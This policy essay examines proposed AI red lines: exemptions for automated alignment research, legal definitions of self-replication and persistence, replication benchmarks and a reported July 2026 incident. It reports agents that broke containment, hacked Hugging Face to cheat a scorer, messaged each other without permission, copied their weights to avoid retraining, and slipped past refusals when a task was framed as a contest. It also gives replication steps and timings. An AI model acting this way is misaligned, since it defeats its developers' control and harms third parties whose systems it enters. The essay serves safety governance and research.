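Both experiments above used teams of agents, which may add to the problem. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that teams found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

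### Results that are easier to check than to find

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to work with a clear test. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. Chen and colleagues made each agent write up its method before seeing the score, so that it could not make up an explanation afterwards. They argue that their tasks avoid the danger Bowkis and colleagues describe, because a benchmark measures whether a fix works.

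That is a good reply when the concern is a specific fault, such as giving in to a user's false belief. It is much weaker when the claim is that a model is safe overall, because somebody has to decide which faults to test for and whether the tests resemble real use. Chen and colleagues admit that their agents can do nothing about a fault that has no test.

MIRI's researchers reject the plan as a reason to settle for a short pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that it might work if developers had a detailed version and were much more cautious than they are now, but they call it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes". They warn that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, while more capable systems would have a better chance but would be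 more dangerous to build. Those first systems would also have to be either aligned already or safe to use while misaligned. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely, and doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident of either.

The 2026 experiments don't refute this, because they concern known faults in existing models, while MIRI is worried about superintelligence. But they suggest that agents can do useful alignment work before they are capable enough to pose the danger MIRI describes, and an exemption could protect that kind of work.

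*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, an online essay, objects more broadly that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are admitting that they can't solve it themselves, and are relying on a method nobody has ever used. The second point proves little, because nobody has aligned a superintelligence by any other method either.

### Whether a ban removes the need

Carlsmith argues that safety research needs AI largely because AI would otherwise push capabilities ahead too fast. If a ban prevented that acceleration, people would have more time to do the safety research themselves, and the case for an exemption would be weaker. Carlsmith supports restraint on capabilities but doubts that the world will manage a long pause.

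Whether to exempt alignment research depends on what else the law restricts. MIRI's draft would limit training runs and human research as well as automated research, so it would leave time for slower work on alignment. If a law banned only automated research, capabilities could keep growing through larger training runs while safety researchers lost the use of their AI agents. Refusing an exemption could then make matters worse.

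### Four exemptions and three projects

An exemption is hard to draft mainly because safety researchers use much the same skills as everyone else in AI. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment*, an online essay, notes that many alignment tasks consist of writing and debugging complex code, using computing power and finding good training data. An agent that can do these tasks can do them for any team, whether or not the team works on safety.

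Capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader argues that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. If so, an exemption for alignment research that agents could also use for capabilities research would help capabilities more.

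An exemption could depend on the purpose of the research, its methods, the place where it happens or what comes out of it. Consider how each would treat three projects that agents might carry out:

- an interpretability tool, which helps people see what is happening inside a model
- a better reward model, which is the network that scores a model's answers during training
- a more efficient training method, which a safety team finds while trying to make its experiments cheaper

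| Exemption | Interpretability tool | Better reward model | More efficient training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| By purpose: research meant to make AI safer | Exempt | Exempt if the developer's stated aim is safety | Arguable, since it makes safety experiments cheaper |
| By method: testing and studying models without changing their weights | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| By place: research at a licensed institute | Allowed there | Allowed there, released after review | Allowed there, but not released |
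| By output: results that don't make AI more capable or cheaper to train | Exempt | Exempt if tests show no such gain | Not exempt, though the method now exists |

An exemption by purpose would be the easiest to abuse. A reward model that penalises lying also tends to make a product more useful, so a developer could honestly describe the same project as safety work or product development. Weston and Foerster attribute some present harms to models' lack of capability. They think users can trick models into breaking their rules because the models don't "understand" what is happening. On that view, almost any improvement in capability could count as safety research.

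A list of permitted methods would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could check whether agents had changed any weights instead of guessing at anyone's motives. But the rule in the table would exclude most of the agents' work in the August study, which was training models to behave better. If the list included reward models, it would permit a technique that developers also use to make their products more capable. The list would also need constant updating, because automated research is meant to find new methods.

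A licensed institute could allow all three projects and control what leaves the building. Of the four exemptions, only this one deals sensibly with the accidental discovery, because staff could report the training method and keep it secret. But the institute would need frontier models to study, plenty of chips and agents good at AI research, which is everything required to run the loop the ban is meant to prevent. A frontier developer's own safety team would be a poor choice, because colleagues at the company would profit from anything that leaked.

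The August study offers a starting point for an exemption by output. Its capability check rejected methods that made a model worse at general tasks, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. A regulator could also reject methods that make a model noticeably better. The check would have to be much broader, though, since the study tested only general knowledge, school maths and following instructions. It would also have to measure training costs, or the efficient method would pass because it produces an equally capable model for less money. Even if a regulator forbade a developer to use a discovery, the developer's staff would still know about it.

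The best option is probably to combine the last two. Agents at a licensed institute would use existing models to work on faults that have agreed tests. Reviewers would check both safety and capability before any result left the institute, and people would still decide whether a model was safe overall. This would protect the kind of research that has gone well so far, while leaving conceptual work, which Carlsmith considers the hardest kind to evaluate, largely to people.

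### What the proposals provide

None of the main proposals exempts alignment research. ControlAI's rule that AI systems should not improve other AI systems applies equally to safety work and other work. Its plan includes developing a science of controllable AI, but under this strict rule people would have to train and correct models without help from today's AI. The Beijing statement is more permissive and would probably have allowed Sonnet 5 to help train Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's researchers set up the project and chose its targets.

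Khanna would let a federal agency approve recursive self-improvement once safeguards exist. Those safeguards may come from alignment research, so his bill would need to specify whether AI can help with that research in the meantime.

MIRI's draft has the most detailed provisions, but it doesn't include a general exemption for alignment research. An international technical body could make exceptions to the limits on training for activities such as safety evaluations, though the United States or China could veto them. Some of these exceptions could permit supervised training runs above the normal maximum of 10^24 operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the body would keep a list of approved techniques.

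The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, regardless of who does it or why. The interpretability tool would normally be legal, but the efficient training method would not. Whether the reward model was legal would depend on how much it improved capabilities. Governments would have to provide a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries, which the safety team in the example would need. The United States and China could also place auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research, which would include many alignment projects.

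The Sanders–Casar bill raises a different problem because it bans systems that can automate AI research, whatever they are used for. An exemption for alignment research would achieve nothing if the agents doing the research were illegal. The bill would have to let someone possess such a system, and the owner could then use it for capabilities research just by giving it a different task.

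## What counts as banned replication or persistence

A ban on self-replicating AI can't forbid all copying, because operators' software starts new instances of commercial models whenever demand rises, without anyone approving each one. Agents also routinely start other agents. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built on GPT-4 that could hand parts of its task to sub-agents, each of which began with a blank memory.

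People also routinely run agents on rented machines. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a tool that sets this up with a single command, using OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. If an agent ran the same command without permission, the result could be technically identical to a lawful deployment. A large number of agents isn't proof of a breach either. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment in the July 2026 incident. That would count as breakout even if OpenAI's staff had started every agent.

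### What an agent copies

To run on a new machine, an agent needs its scaffold, its saved memory and a way to call its model, but not necessarily a copy of the weights.

An agent that copies itself without its model's weights has much less to copy. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from March 2026, the text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another come to about 50 kilobytes, or perhaps a megabyte with the agent's history and to-do list. The rest of the scaffold can be downloaded for free. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, a million times as much as a megabyte of text. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, that megabyte would upload in about a second and the weights in about nine days.

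A definition that covers only copying a model's weights would miss the easiest kind of replication. But copying the weights is more serious, because the new copy no longer depends on a provider that could cut it off.

The word "itself" is also ambiguous. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the agents running on Claude and GPT models copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, a different company's model stored on their starting machine. A defence lawyer could argue that Claude had not copied itself. *Persona self-replication experiment*, another online post, argues that an AI's "self" could be the instance, the weights, the persona, the lineage or the whole scaffolded system, and that each implies a different kind of replication. Its experiment moved a persona from one model to others by retraining the receiving models.

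The Beijing statement from IDAIS partly avoids this problem by also covering new systems of similar or greater ability. A simpler solution is to leave out "itself" and forbid agents from starting *any* agent, or moving any model's weights, without permission.

A ban also has to specify whether a copy counts before it runs. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria et al., 2025) cites a definition that requires "a separate, running copy with equivalent functionality". That makes sense for a scaffold, which does nothing until somebody starts it. But waiting until copied weights are running would be too late, because anyone with access to the outside machine could already run or modify the model.

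SOCK, a set of tests, goes to the other extreme by including very minor actions. In its easiest task, an agent only has to copy its own code within the same folder, and a model can pass another task by starting a harmless command. Such tasks may help measure skill, but a law based on them would ban ordinary programming.

### Permission, place and payment

In an example from *Personality Self-Replicators*, Alice tells her agent to make a copy of itself on DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files and starts the new agent. This is replication, but it is harmless because Alice asked for it, pays for the server and can delete it in the morning.

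If the agent had done the same thing unasked, it would be the behaviour the bans are meant to prevent, even though DigitalOcean would still have agreed to rent out the server. If Alice had asked for a copy on a hacked server, her approval should not make it legal. So permission needs to come from both the person responsible for the agent and the owner of the machine. The Beijing rule requires human approval and assistance but doesn't specify whose, so a criminal who told an agent to spread across other people's computers and gave it the passwords could claim to have supplied the approval and the assistance.

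A rule that covers only outside machines would miss some unauthorized copies. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents could create an "unauthorized internal deployment", meaning a copy that runs secretly on the developer's own servers.

Payment is more useful as evidence of banned replication or persistence than as part of the definition. An agent that pays for servers from its own earnings is harder to cut off than one using a person's credit card, but some hosts offer free servers, so an agent could replicate without paying anyone.

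The most important factor is whether anyone can stop the copy. A host can shut down the server, a model provider can refuse the agent's requests, and a bank can block its card. These measures could all fail against an agent that runs an open-weight model on a network with no central operator and pays in cryptocurrency. The essay mentions Moltbunker, a project that promised agents such a network. The essay's author suspects it is a scam but thinks a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

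Alice could tell her agent to copy itself to a network whose users have agreed to run it, but where nobody can switch the copy off. Her permission should therefore count only if she can still stop the copy.

### What persistence adds

An agent can escape control over time without copying itself. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, defines persistence as the ability to keep access to computing and "evade coming back under human control for extended periods". This definition would not cover an agent whose owner has forgotten about it, because the agent isn't evading anyone.

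Anthropic once used wording that better fits a forgotten agent. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company as testing for progress towards several abilities, including "surviving autonomously in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". A forgotten agent survives in this sense, but so does one that works overnight while its owner sleeps. The law needs a time limit to separate them, and any limit will be somewhat arbitrary. A month seems reasonable for most agents, since an owner who still wants one running can easily say so.

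Disobeying an order to stop is a much clearer breach. Sanders's office lists "subverting shutdown commands" among the dangerous abilities his bill would outlaw, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) would require an off-switch on all advanced AI systems. But an off-switch would not stop a forgotten agent, because nobody would remember to use the switch.

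The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a bill from Rep. Sherman, would fund ways to detect and prevent "self-preservation" in AI. Self-preservation is a poor basis for a ban because an inspector can see that an agent kept running after an order to stop, but can't easily show why it did.

Ordinary servers restart their programs after a power cut, so an agent that schedules its own restart is not necessarily suspicious. One of METR's tasks in 2023 was to write a script that restarted the agent whenever its machine restarted. SOCK's persistence scale runs from 0 to 5, with scheduled restarts at level 2, changes to the core of the operating system at level 4 and changes to the hardware at level 5. A restart should count as a breach only if it undoes an order to stop. The order would then have to cancel any scheduled restarts, or an old script could bring the agent back.

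### The definitions on offer

The Beijing statement says that no AI system should "be able to" copy itself without approval and assistance. Taken literally, this forbids the ability, even if a system never uses it. Current agents can easily copy a few text files to a server and start a program, so the rule could ban nearly every coding agent with internet access. The rule is more workable if it applies to what systems do rather than what they are able to do.

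METR's "autonomous replication and adaptation" is also about ability. A system meets the definition to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new machines and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another

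METR left the ability to steal the weights or escape from the developer out of its definition because Kinniment and colleagues wanted it to remain useful if somebody else had already leaked or stolen the weights. The definition works well for judging how dangerous a model could become. It would be a bad definition of an offence, because it wouldn't cover an agent that had copied itself to a hundred servers without permission but couldn't earn money.

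Legislators can borrow little from company frameworks. Under an early version of Anthropic's policy, a 50% success rate on a list of tasks counted as an early sign of self-replication ability. One reader objected that a model might have the ability and still fail because the tests hadn't brought it out. According to the website Live in the Future, Anthropic dropped self-replication as a threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

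In its brief on a new regulator, ControlAI doesn't define "unauthorised replication" or specify whose authorisation counts. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a later draft for Britain, contains no offence of replication. It would restrict related skills instead, such as breaking into computer systems or obtaining money "independently", and ministers could add replication to the list. (The text before Parliament may differ.)

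The draft's definition of "independently" is useful, though. A system acts independently if the human role is "nominal or perfunctory", or if a person only provides resources or access at the system's direction. Under this test, someone who gave an agent passwords because it asked for them would not count as having controlled it.

### Six cases

A narrow rule could combine the useful parts of these definitions:

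> An AI system must not replicate, meaning start an AI agent or copy a model's weights to another computer, unless both the person responsible for the system and the computer's owner permit it. The responsible person may give permission in advance, but must limit how many copies can run, where and for how long, and must be able to stop them all. To limit persistence, whoever runs an AI agent must name a person who can stop it. The agent must stop when that person orders it to, and must also stop after 30 days unless that person renews its permission.

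The table applies this wording and the existing definitions to six cases. It treats the Beijing and ControlAI rules as rules about conduct. In the fourth and fifth cases, the agent has no permission, and in the fifth, nobody has run the weights yet.

| Case | IDAIS | METR's definition | ControlAI's "unauthorised replication" | AISI's definition of persistence | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
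| A data centre adds instances automatically | Allowed: the operator's software makes the copies | Not met | Allowed | Not met | Allowed up to the operator's limit |
| An agent starts ten sub-agents | Banned, unless approving the task is enough | Not met | Allowed if the operator permits it | Not met | Allowed within limits set in advance |
| A person downloads open weights | Allowed | Not met | Allowed if the licence permits it | Not met | Allowed: no AI system made the copy |
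| An agent rents a server and installs only its scaffold | Banned | Not met: it installs no weights | Banned if a scaffold counts | Met if the agent stays out of reach | Banned |
| An agent places weights on an outside machine | Banned | Not met by this alone | Banned | Not met until the copy runs | Banned |
| A forgotten agent keeps running on a valid payment card | Allowed: it makes no copy | Not met by this alone | Allowed | Not met: it evades nobody | Banned after 30 days |

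ControlAI's separate rule on breakout would probably also cover the rented server and the outside machine. The main gap in the existing definitions is the forgotten agent. This is the mildest of the three cases that the proposed wording would ban, so a small fine might be enough, depending on what the law requires the owner to have known or intended.

The Beijing rule is awkward to apply to sub-agents because each one is a new system of similar ability. A person could approve ten of them individually, but not the thousands that a large task might need. Under the proposed wording, the operator could allow, for example, up to 50 sub-agents on the company's own machines until the task ends. The limit would also have to count sub-agents started by other sub-agents. If it only stopped each agent from starting more than ten, three generations of sub-agents could total 1,110.

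An operator could still get around the rule by setting a limit of a billion copies, so a regulator would need the power to reject limits that don't restrict anything. Renewals could also become a formality. A company with 10,000 agents would have to renew more than 300 a day, and would soon be tempted to automate the renewals. The law could let one person renew a whole group of agents doing the same job, but invalidate any renewal in which the human role was "nominal or perfunctory".

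## Why replication became a red line and how dangerous it is

Concern about AI copying itself predates today's chatbots. In 2017, AI researchers at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on principles that included strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves. In 2023, the group now called METR developed a set of tasks to test for this risk. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues built that year could complete only the easiest tasks.

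Replication soon appeared in frontier developers' safety frameworks and, from March 2024, in the Beijing statement and most later lists of red lines. Meanwhile, developers were weakening their own rules on replication, although models were not getting worse at it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* recounts that Anthropic's policy at first required stronger safeguards for models able to replicate. In 2024 the company reduced this ability to a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and in 2026 it dropped the threshold. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

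This red line appeals to people partly because most have heard of computer viruses and can easily picture replication. Unauthorised replication also has no obvious legitimate use. A ban on automated research would force OpenAI to give up most of its agents, but a ban on unauthorised copying would not take away anything developers would openly say they want. That may be why Chinese and Western scientists could agree on this red line so early.

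The more serious reason is that replication can put an agent beyond its developer's control. A developer can stop an agent on its own servers by shutting them down, but once the agent has spread, somebody has to find and disable every copy. If defenders find 99 copies out of 100, the last one can replicate again. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Those means would not stop a copy running on somebody else's machine.

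### Early tests

The first prominent claim that AI had crossed the replication red line came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They put each model in a scaffold that helped it plan, told it to "replicate yourself" and did not intervene further. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running on the device at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In a 2025 follow-up, a smaller Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (weights) succeeded in 70% of trials.

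The set-up made the task much easier than an escape would be. The researchers had asked the system to copy itself, it already had access to its weights and a suitable computer, and nobody was trying to stop it. It did not have to earn money or break into anything, so the result fell short of METR's definition of autonomous replication. Pan and colleagues nevertheless warned that AI systems could form a species and collude against people, which would require far more than installing software on one machine.

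Still, the Fudan experiments went further than earlier evaluations, in which, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, agents lacked the planning and persistence for even some of the separate tasks involved. The Fudan agents completed the whole copying procedure using models weaker than the best of the time. The harder question was then how an agent would get access to a suitable computer.

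The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) covered more of the steps in replication. Its 20 families of tasks fall into four groups: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new computers, and persisting there. On 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

This scoring method is generous, because an agent that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A real intruder may not get ten attempts, since a failed break-in can alert the owner. The Institute also scored each skill separately, so an agent never had to do everything in sequence. The trend is clearer than the absolute level of ability. By the Institute's measurements, models' success at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.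 It reported no case in which a model tried to replicate spontaneously.

### The 2026 results

In May 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research tested hacking and copying together. Each agent had to break into a web server, get the login details for the machine behind it, and install a model and scaffold on that machine. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. Only the Qwen agents copied their own weights, because the Claude and GPT agents don't have access to theirs.

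| Model | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% | 27% |

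The headline figures exclude attempts in which the model refused. This makes sense for measuring ability, but it overstates how often GPT-5.4 replicated when asked, since the model refused more than half the time.

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, Claude's improvement came almost entirely from copying rather than hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 attempts but produced only two working copies, usually because it failed to transfer the weights or get the model running. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often and produced 29 working copies.

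Palisade's researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. Copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts on a second target, and the next generation succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and did not intervene afterward.

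The researchers had made the targets easy, though. Each server had one simple weakness, had no intrusion detection, and stored login details in a way real websites rarely do. The agents also had the target's address.

In tests announced on 12 October, Anthropic examined whether models could find vulnerable household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading without help. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the many steps involved. When Anthropic simplified the tests by removing some security steps, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish.

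Anthropic concluded that small models might be months away from replicating on commercial devices, and added that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

### METR's chain of events

In November 2024 METR published its "rogue replication" threat model, which describes how replication could become a disaster. In this model, AI agents get hold of a model's weights, obtain money and computers, avoid shutdown and grow in number. Failure at any of these stages would stop the process or keep it small.

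**Obtaining weights.** An agent running on an open-weight model can download its own weights, while one running on a closed model would have to steal them from the developer, which is hard. This difference matters more than it did in 2024 because open-weight models have become much better at the other steps of replication. In Palisade's test, a Qwen model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip did as well as GPT-5.4.

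**Obtaining money and computers.** Renting that chip costs $1 to $2 an hour, so an agent would need to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep one copy running. Plenty of people earn more than that online, but a thousand copies would need up to $48,000 a day and would compete with one another for the same work. An agent could avoid paying rent by hacking into servers, but few servers on the open internet have suitable chips. Palisade's researchers judged that the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory was probably finding servers that have the chips and are weak enough for current open-weight models to break into.

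Anthropic's October tests cast the most doubt on this part of the chain. If small models can spread through household devices, the shortage of powerful servers will protect people much less. But Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a security expert, Watkins, who considers it infeasible for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate because it needs too much computing power.

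**Avoiding shutdown.** Each replication in Palisade's test took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically needed ten days to detect an intrusion, according to 2024 figures from the security firm Mandiant. Some of the experts in Live Science expect a monitored company to detect one sooner, because moving hundreds of gigabytes would look suspicious. That is reasonable for an ordinary office, but companies with AI chips routinely move large models. The Qwen3.5-122B files, at about 119 gigabytes, would take 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection.

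As with a disease, the number of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one other before somebody removes it. Suppose a copy makes one attempt an hour and succeeds 9% of the time, which was the success rate of the second generation in Palisade's test. Over ten days it would make about 22 copies. If defenders removed every copy within ten hours, each would make at most 0.9 on average, and the population would die out. The calculation assumes an endless supply of badly protected computers, so the figure of 22 is far too high for the real internet. But it suggests that faster detection could stop an outbreak even if models remained just as good at replicating.

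Copies could also become better at spreading through natural selection, as viruses do. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) found that small language models can replicate and evolve, and that selection adapts them to narrow niches. However, selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a language model can reduce its own rate to zero, which may halt its evolution. A model can also reproduce by training a new model on its outputs, but Hintze found this technically and economically infeasible for large models. So a large model would probably spread as exact copies, which would all share any weakness that defenders found in one.

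### The July 2026 incident

The breach of Hugging Face, the best-known case of AI agents getting out of control, happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The trouble had started in May, when agents in training began leaving one another messages in a shared internal system, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. On 26 May one of them reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the security response in July did not understand its extent. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared system, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed its tests.

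By 8 July agents had found another way online. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* puts the total at about 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories.

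The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Most already had the answers, but they wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer, though none of this raised their scores.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, without yet knowing which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on the company's site. OpenAI found out only on 19 July, after agents in a separate test moved to OpenAI's own systems and set off an alarm. By then, agents had been back on the internet for 11 days, and eight days had passed since they first broke into Hugging Face. Discovery took nearly eight weeks, counting from the first unauthorised connection in May.

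On the public evidence, the agents broke out but did not replicate. OpenAI's own testing software had started them, and OpenAI does not report that they copied their model anywhere. They left attack software on other companies' machines, and Hugging Face found that the system controlling the attack could move itself from place to place. But these seem to have been tools the agents used, not copies of the agents.

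Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this for the whole period. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research did not cover what happened inside OpenAI between 13 and 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who points out that the agents could have copied their weights or set up hidden deployments in that time. Patel doubts that they did, because he thinks the consequences would have been obvious by now. OpenAI has since quarantined the research model's weights, but that would not affect a copy elsewhere.

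Other developers have had smaller incidents. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found three in which its models entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises, and two of the victims did not notice until Anthropic told them. Meta reported something similar.

A law that banned only replication probably wouldn't have covered any of this. ControlAI's separate rule against breakout, which gets much less attention, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

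### Whether an AI would try

One objection is that an ability is harmless if nothing leads a system to use it. In support of this, the UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts to replicate, and in the Fudan and Palisade tests, people told the agents to do so.

Researchers have seen models try to replicate unprompted, but mostly in situations the researchers had arranged. In a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus learned from training documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had the chance, it then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. In a 2025 study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate while managing a group of servers under pressure.

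The second result is harder to interpret, because an agent whose job is to keep a service available has an innocent reason to start more copies of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer version of such a test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to free up resources. An agent that starts a copy elsewhere might be preserving itself or just doing its job, though the difference may not matter much to someone trying to stop it.

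The motive to replicate could also come from people. Criminals already release malware that spreads by itself, and they could instruct an open-weight model to do the same. Safety training would be a weak barrier. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of Palisade's requests in the first round, but the researchers could often get around refusals by presenting the task as a security contest, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. A ban therefore has to cover people who release a replicating model as well as developers whose systems escape. It would deter some people from releasing one, though presumably not those who already write malware.

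### Whether a copy would matter

Sceptics also argue that an escaped copy would be weak, because it would have to run on whatever hardware it could rent or steal while defenders used the best models on the best chips. They say it would fall behind as newer models came out, just as a business built on GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, would have little chance against competitors using today's models.

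This seems right about a small model earning money legally. It is less reassuring about crime, where an agent only needs to find poorly defended targets, as household devices often are. Small models are also improving quickly, and a model that falls behind the frontier keeps the abilities it had. An agent that could break into a neglected server this year could still break into it next year if nobody had fixed it.

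The hardware argument fails if the copy stays inside a frontier developer. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, fears a "rogue deployment" in which agents secretly keep running on the company's own chips. They would not need to earn money, and they could bring more capable models into the group as the company built them. After studying the July incident, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be able to set up such a deployment within six months. This is one person's forecast, but it is hard to dismiss because agents in that incident obtained administrator access to a research cluster.

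The July incident suggests a more basic objection, that agents can do serious damage without copying themselves. An experiment at Anthropic illustrates this on a small scale. Researchers gave three instances of one Claude model conflicting versions of a programming task on a shared project. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports that the agents attacked one another with malware that copied itself, though the model did not copy itself.

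Replication matters mainly because it makes an AI harder to stop after it has done damage. When OpenAI discovered the July attack, it could stop the tests and lock away the model's weights. If the agents had placed working copies on even a few computers outside OpenAI's control, the company would have had to find those computers and get their owners' help to shut the copies down.

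## Requirements to state and demonstrate bounds

To enforce a ban on replication or breakout, a regulator has to show that a system did something forbidden. Under the ban on unbounded AI, the burden of proof falls on the developer, who would have to state what its system won't do and justify the claim.

On the Future of Life Institute podcast, ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, said developers should be able to state before deployment what an AI system will and won't be able to do, just as engineers work out how many cars a bridge can carry before anyone builds it. AI developers don't know what a model can do until they have trained it, and people may still be finding new abilities a year later. Miotti would require bounds only on dangerous or illegal abilities, such as helping someone develop biological weapons, and would let developers choose how to demonstrate them.

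ControlAI's brief for legislators would have AI developers demonstrate bounds with a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the aerospace and car industries also use them. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the name without the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of use. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. Most proposed safety cases for frontier AI are instead made after training, on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can become "paper safety", where the document is used to rubber-stamp a decision.

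ControlAI's rule seems to require the older kind of safety case, because it forbids both developing and deploying a system without one. Nobody can test a model before training it, so the case at that stage would have to rely on the data, the design and the planned restrictions.

### Ability, access and choice

Suppose a developer claims that its agent won't break into other companies' computers. It could try to show that the agent lacks the skill, that the agent cannot reach those computers, or that the agent could break in but won't. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls these arguments inability, control and trustworthiness. It adds a fourth, deference, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that people have reason to trust.

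An inability argument no longer holds once somebody improves the model or gives it better tools. A control argument fails if the software around the model has a flaw. Trustworthiness is the hardest to show because it depends on tendencies in weights that nobody can read. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should treat control over capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, so that they have a fallback if alignment fails. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, considers methods based on capabilities too immature for systematic governance and would rather start with factors outside the model, such as the permissions the model is given.

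Any of these arguments would satisfy ControlAI's wording, since the case only has to show why the AI "won't use" a dangerous capability. On the podcast, Miotti described a much stricter version, based on what a system is *able* to do. A model that could design a dangerous virus but reliably refused to do so might meet the brief's requirement, but it would violate a rule about ability.

Limits on what a model may write are also hard to state. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who asked for it and why. For example, an explanation of a software flaw helps engineers fix it and criminals exploit it, and a bound on content alone can't allow the first use while preventing the second.

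### Narrow design

Bounds are easiest to state for a system built for one task. Miotti's examples are AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and a network that looks for cancer in medical images. Neither can hack a computer unless someone connects it to tools that can.

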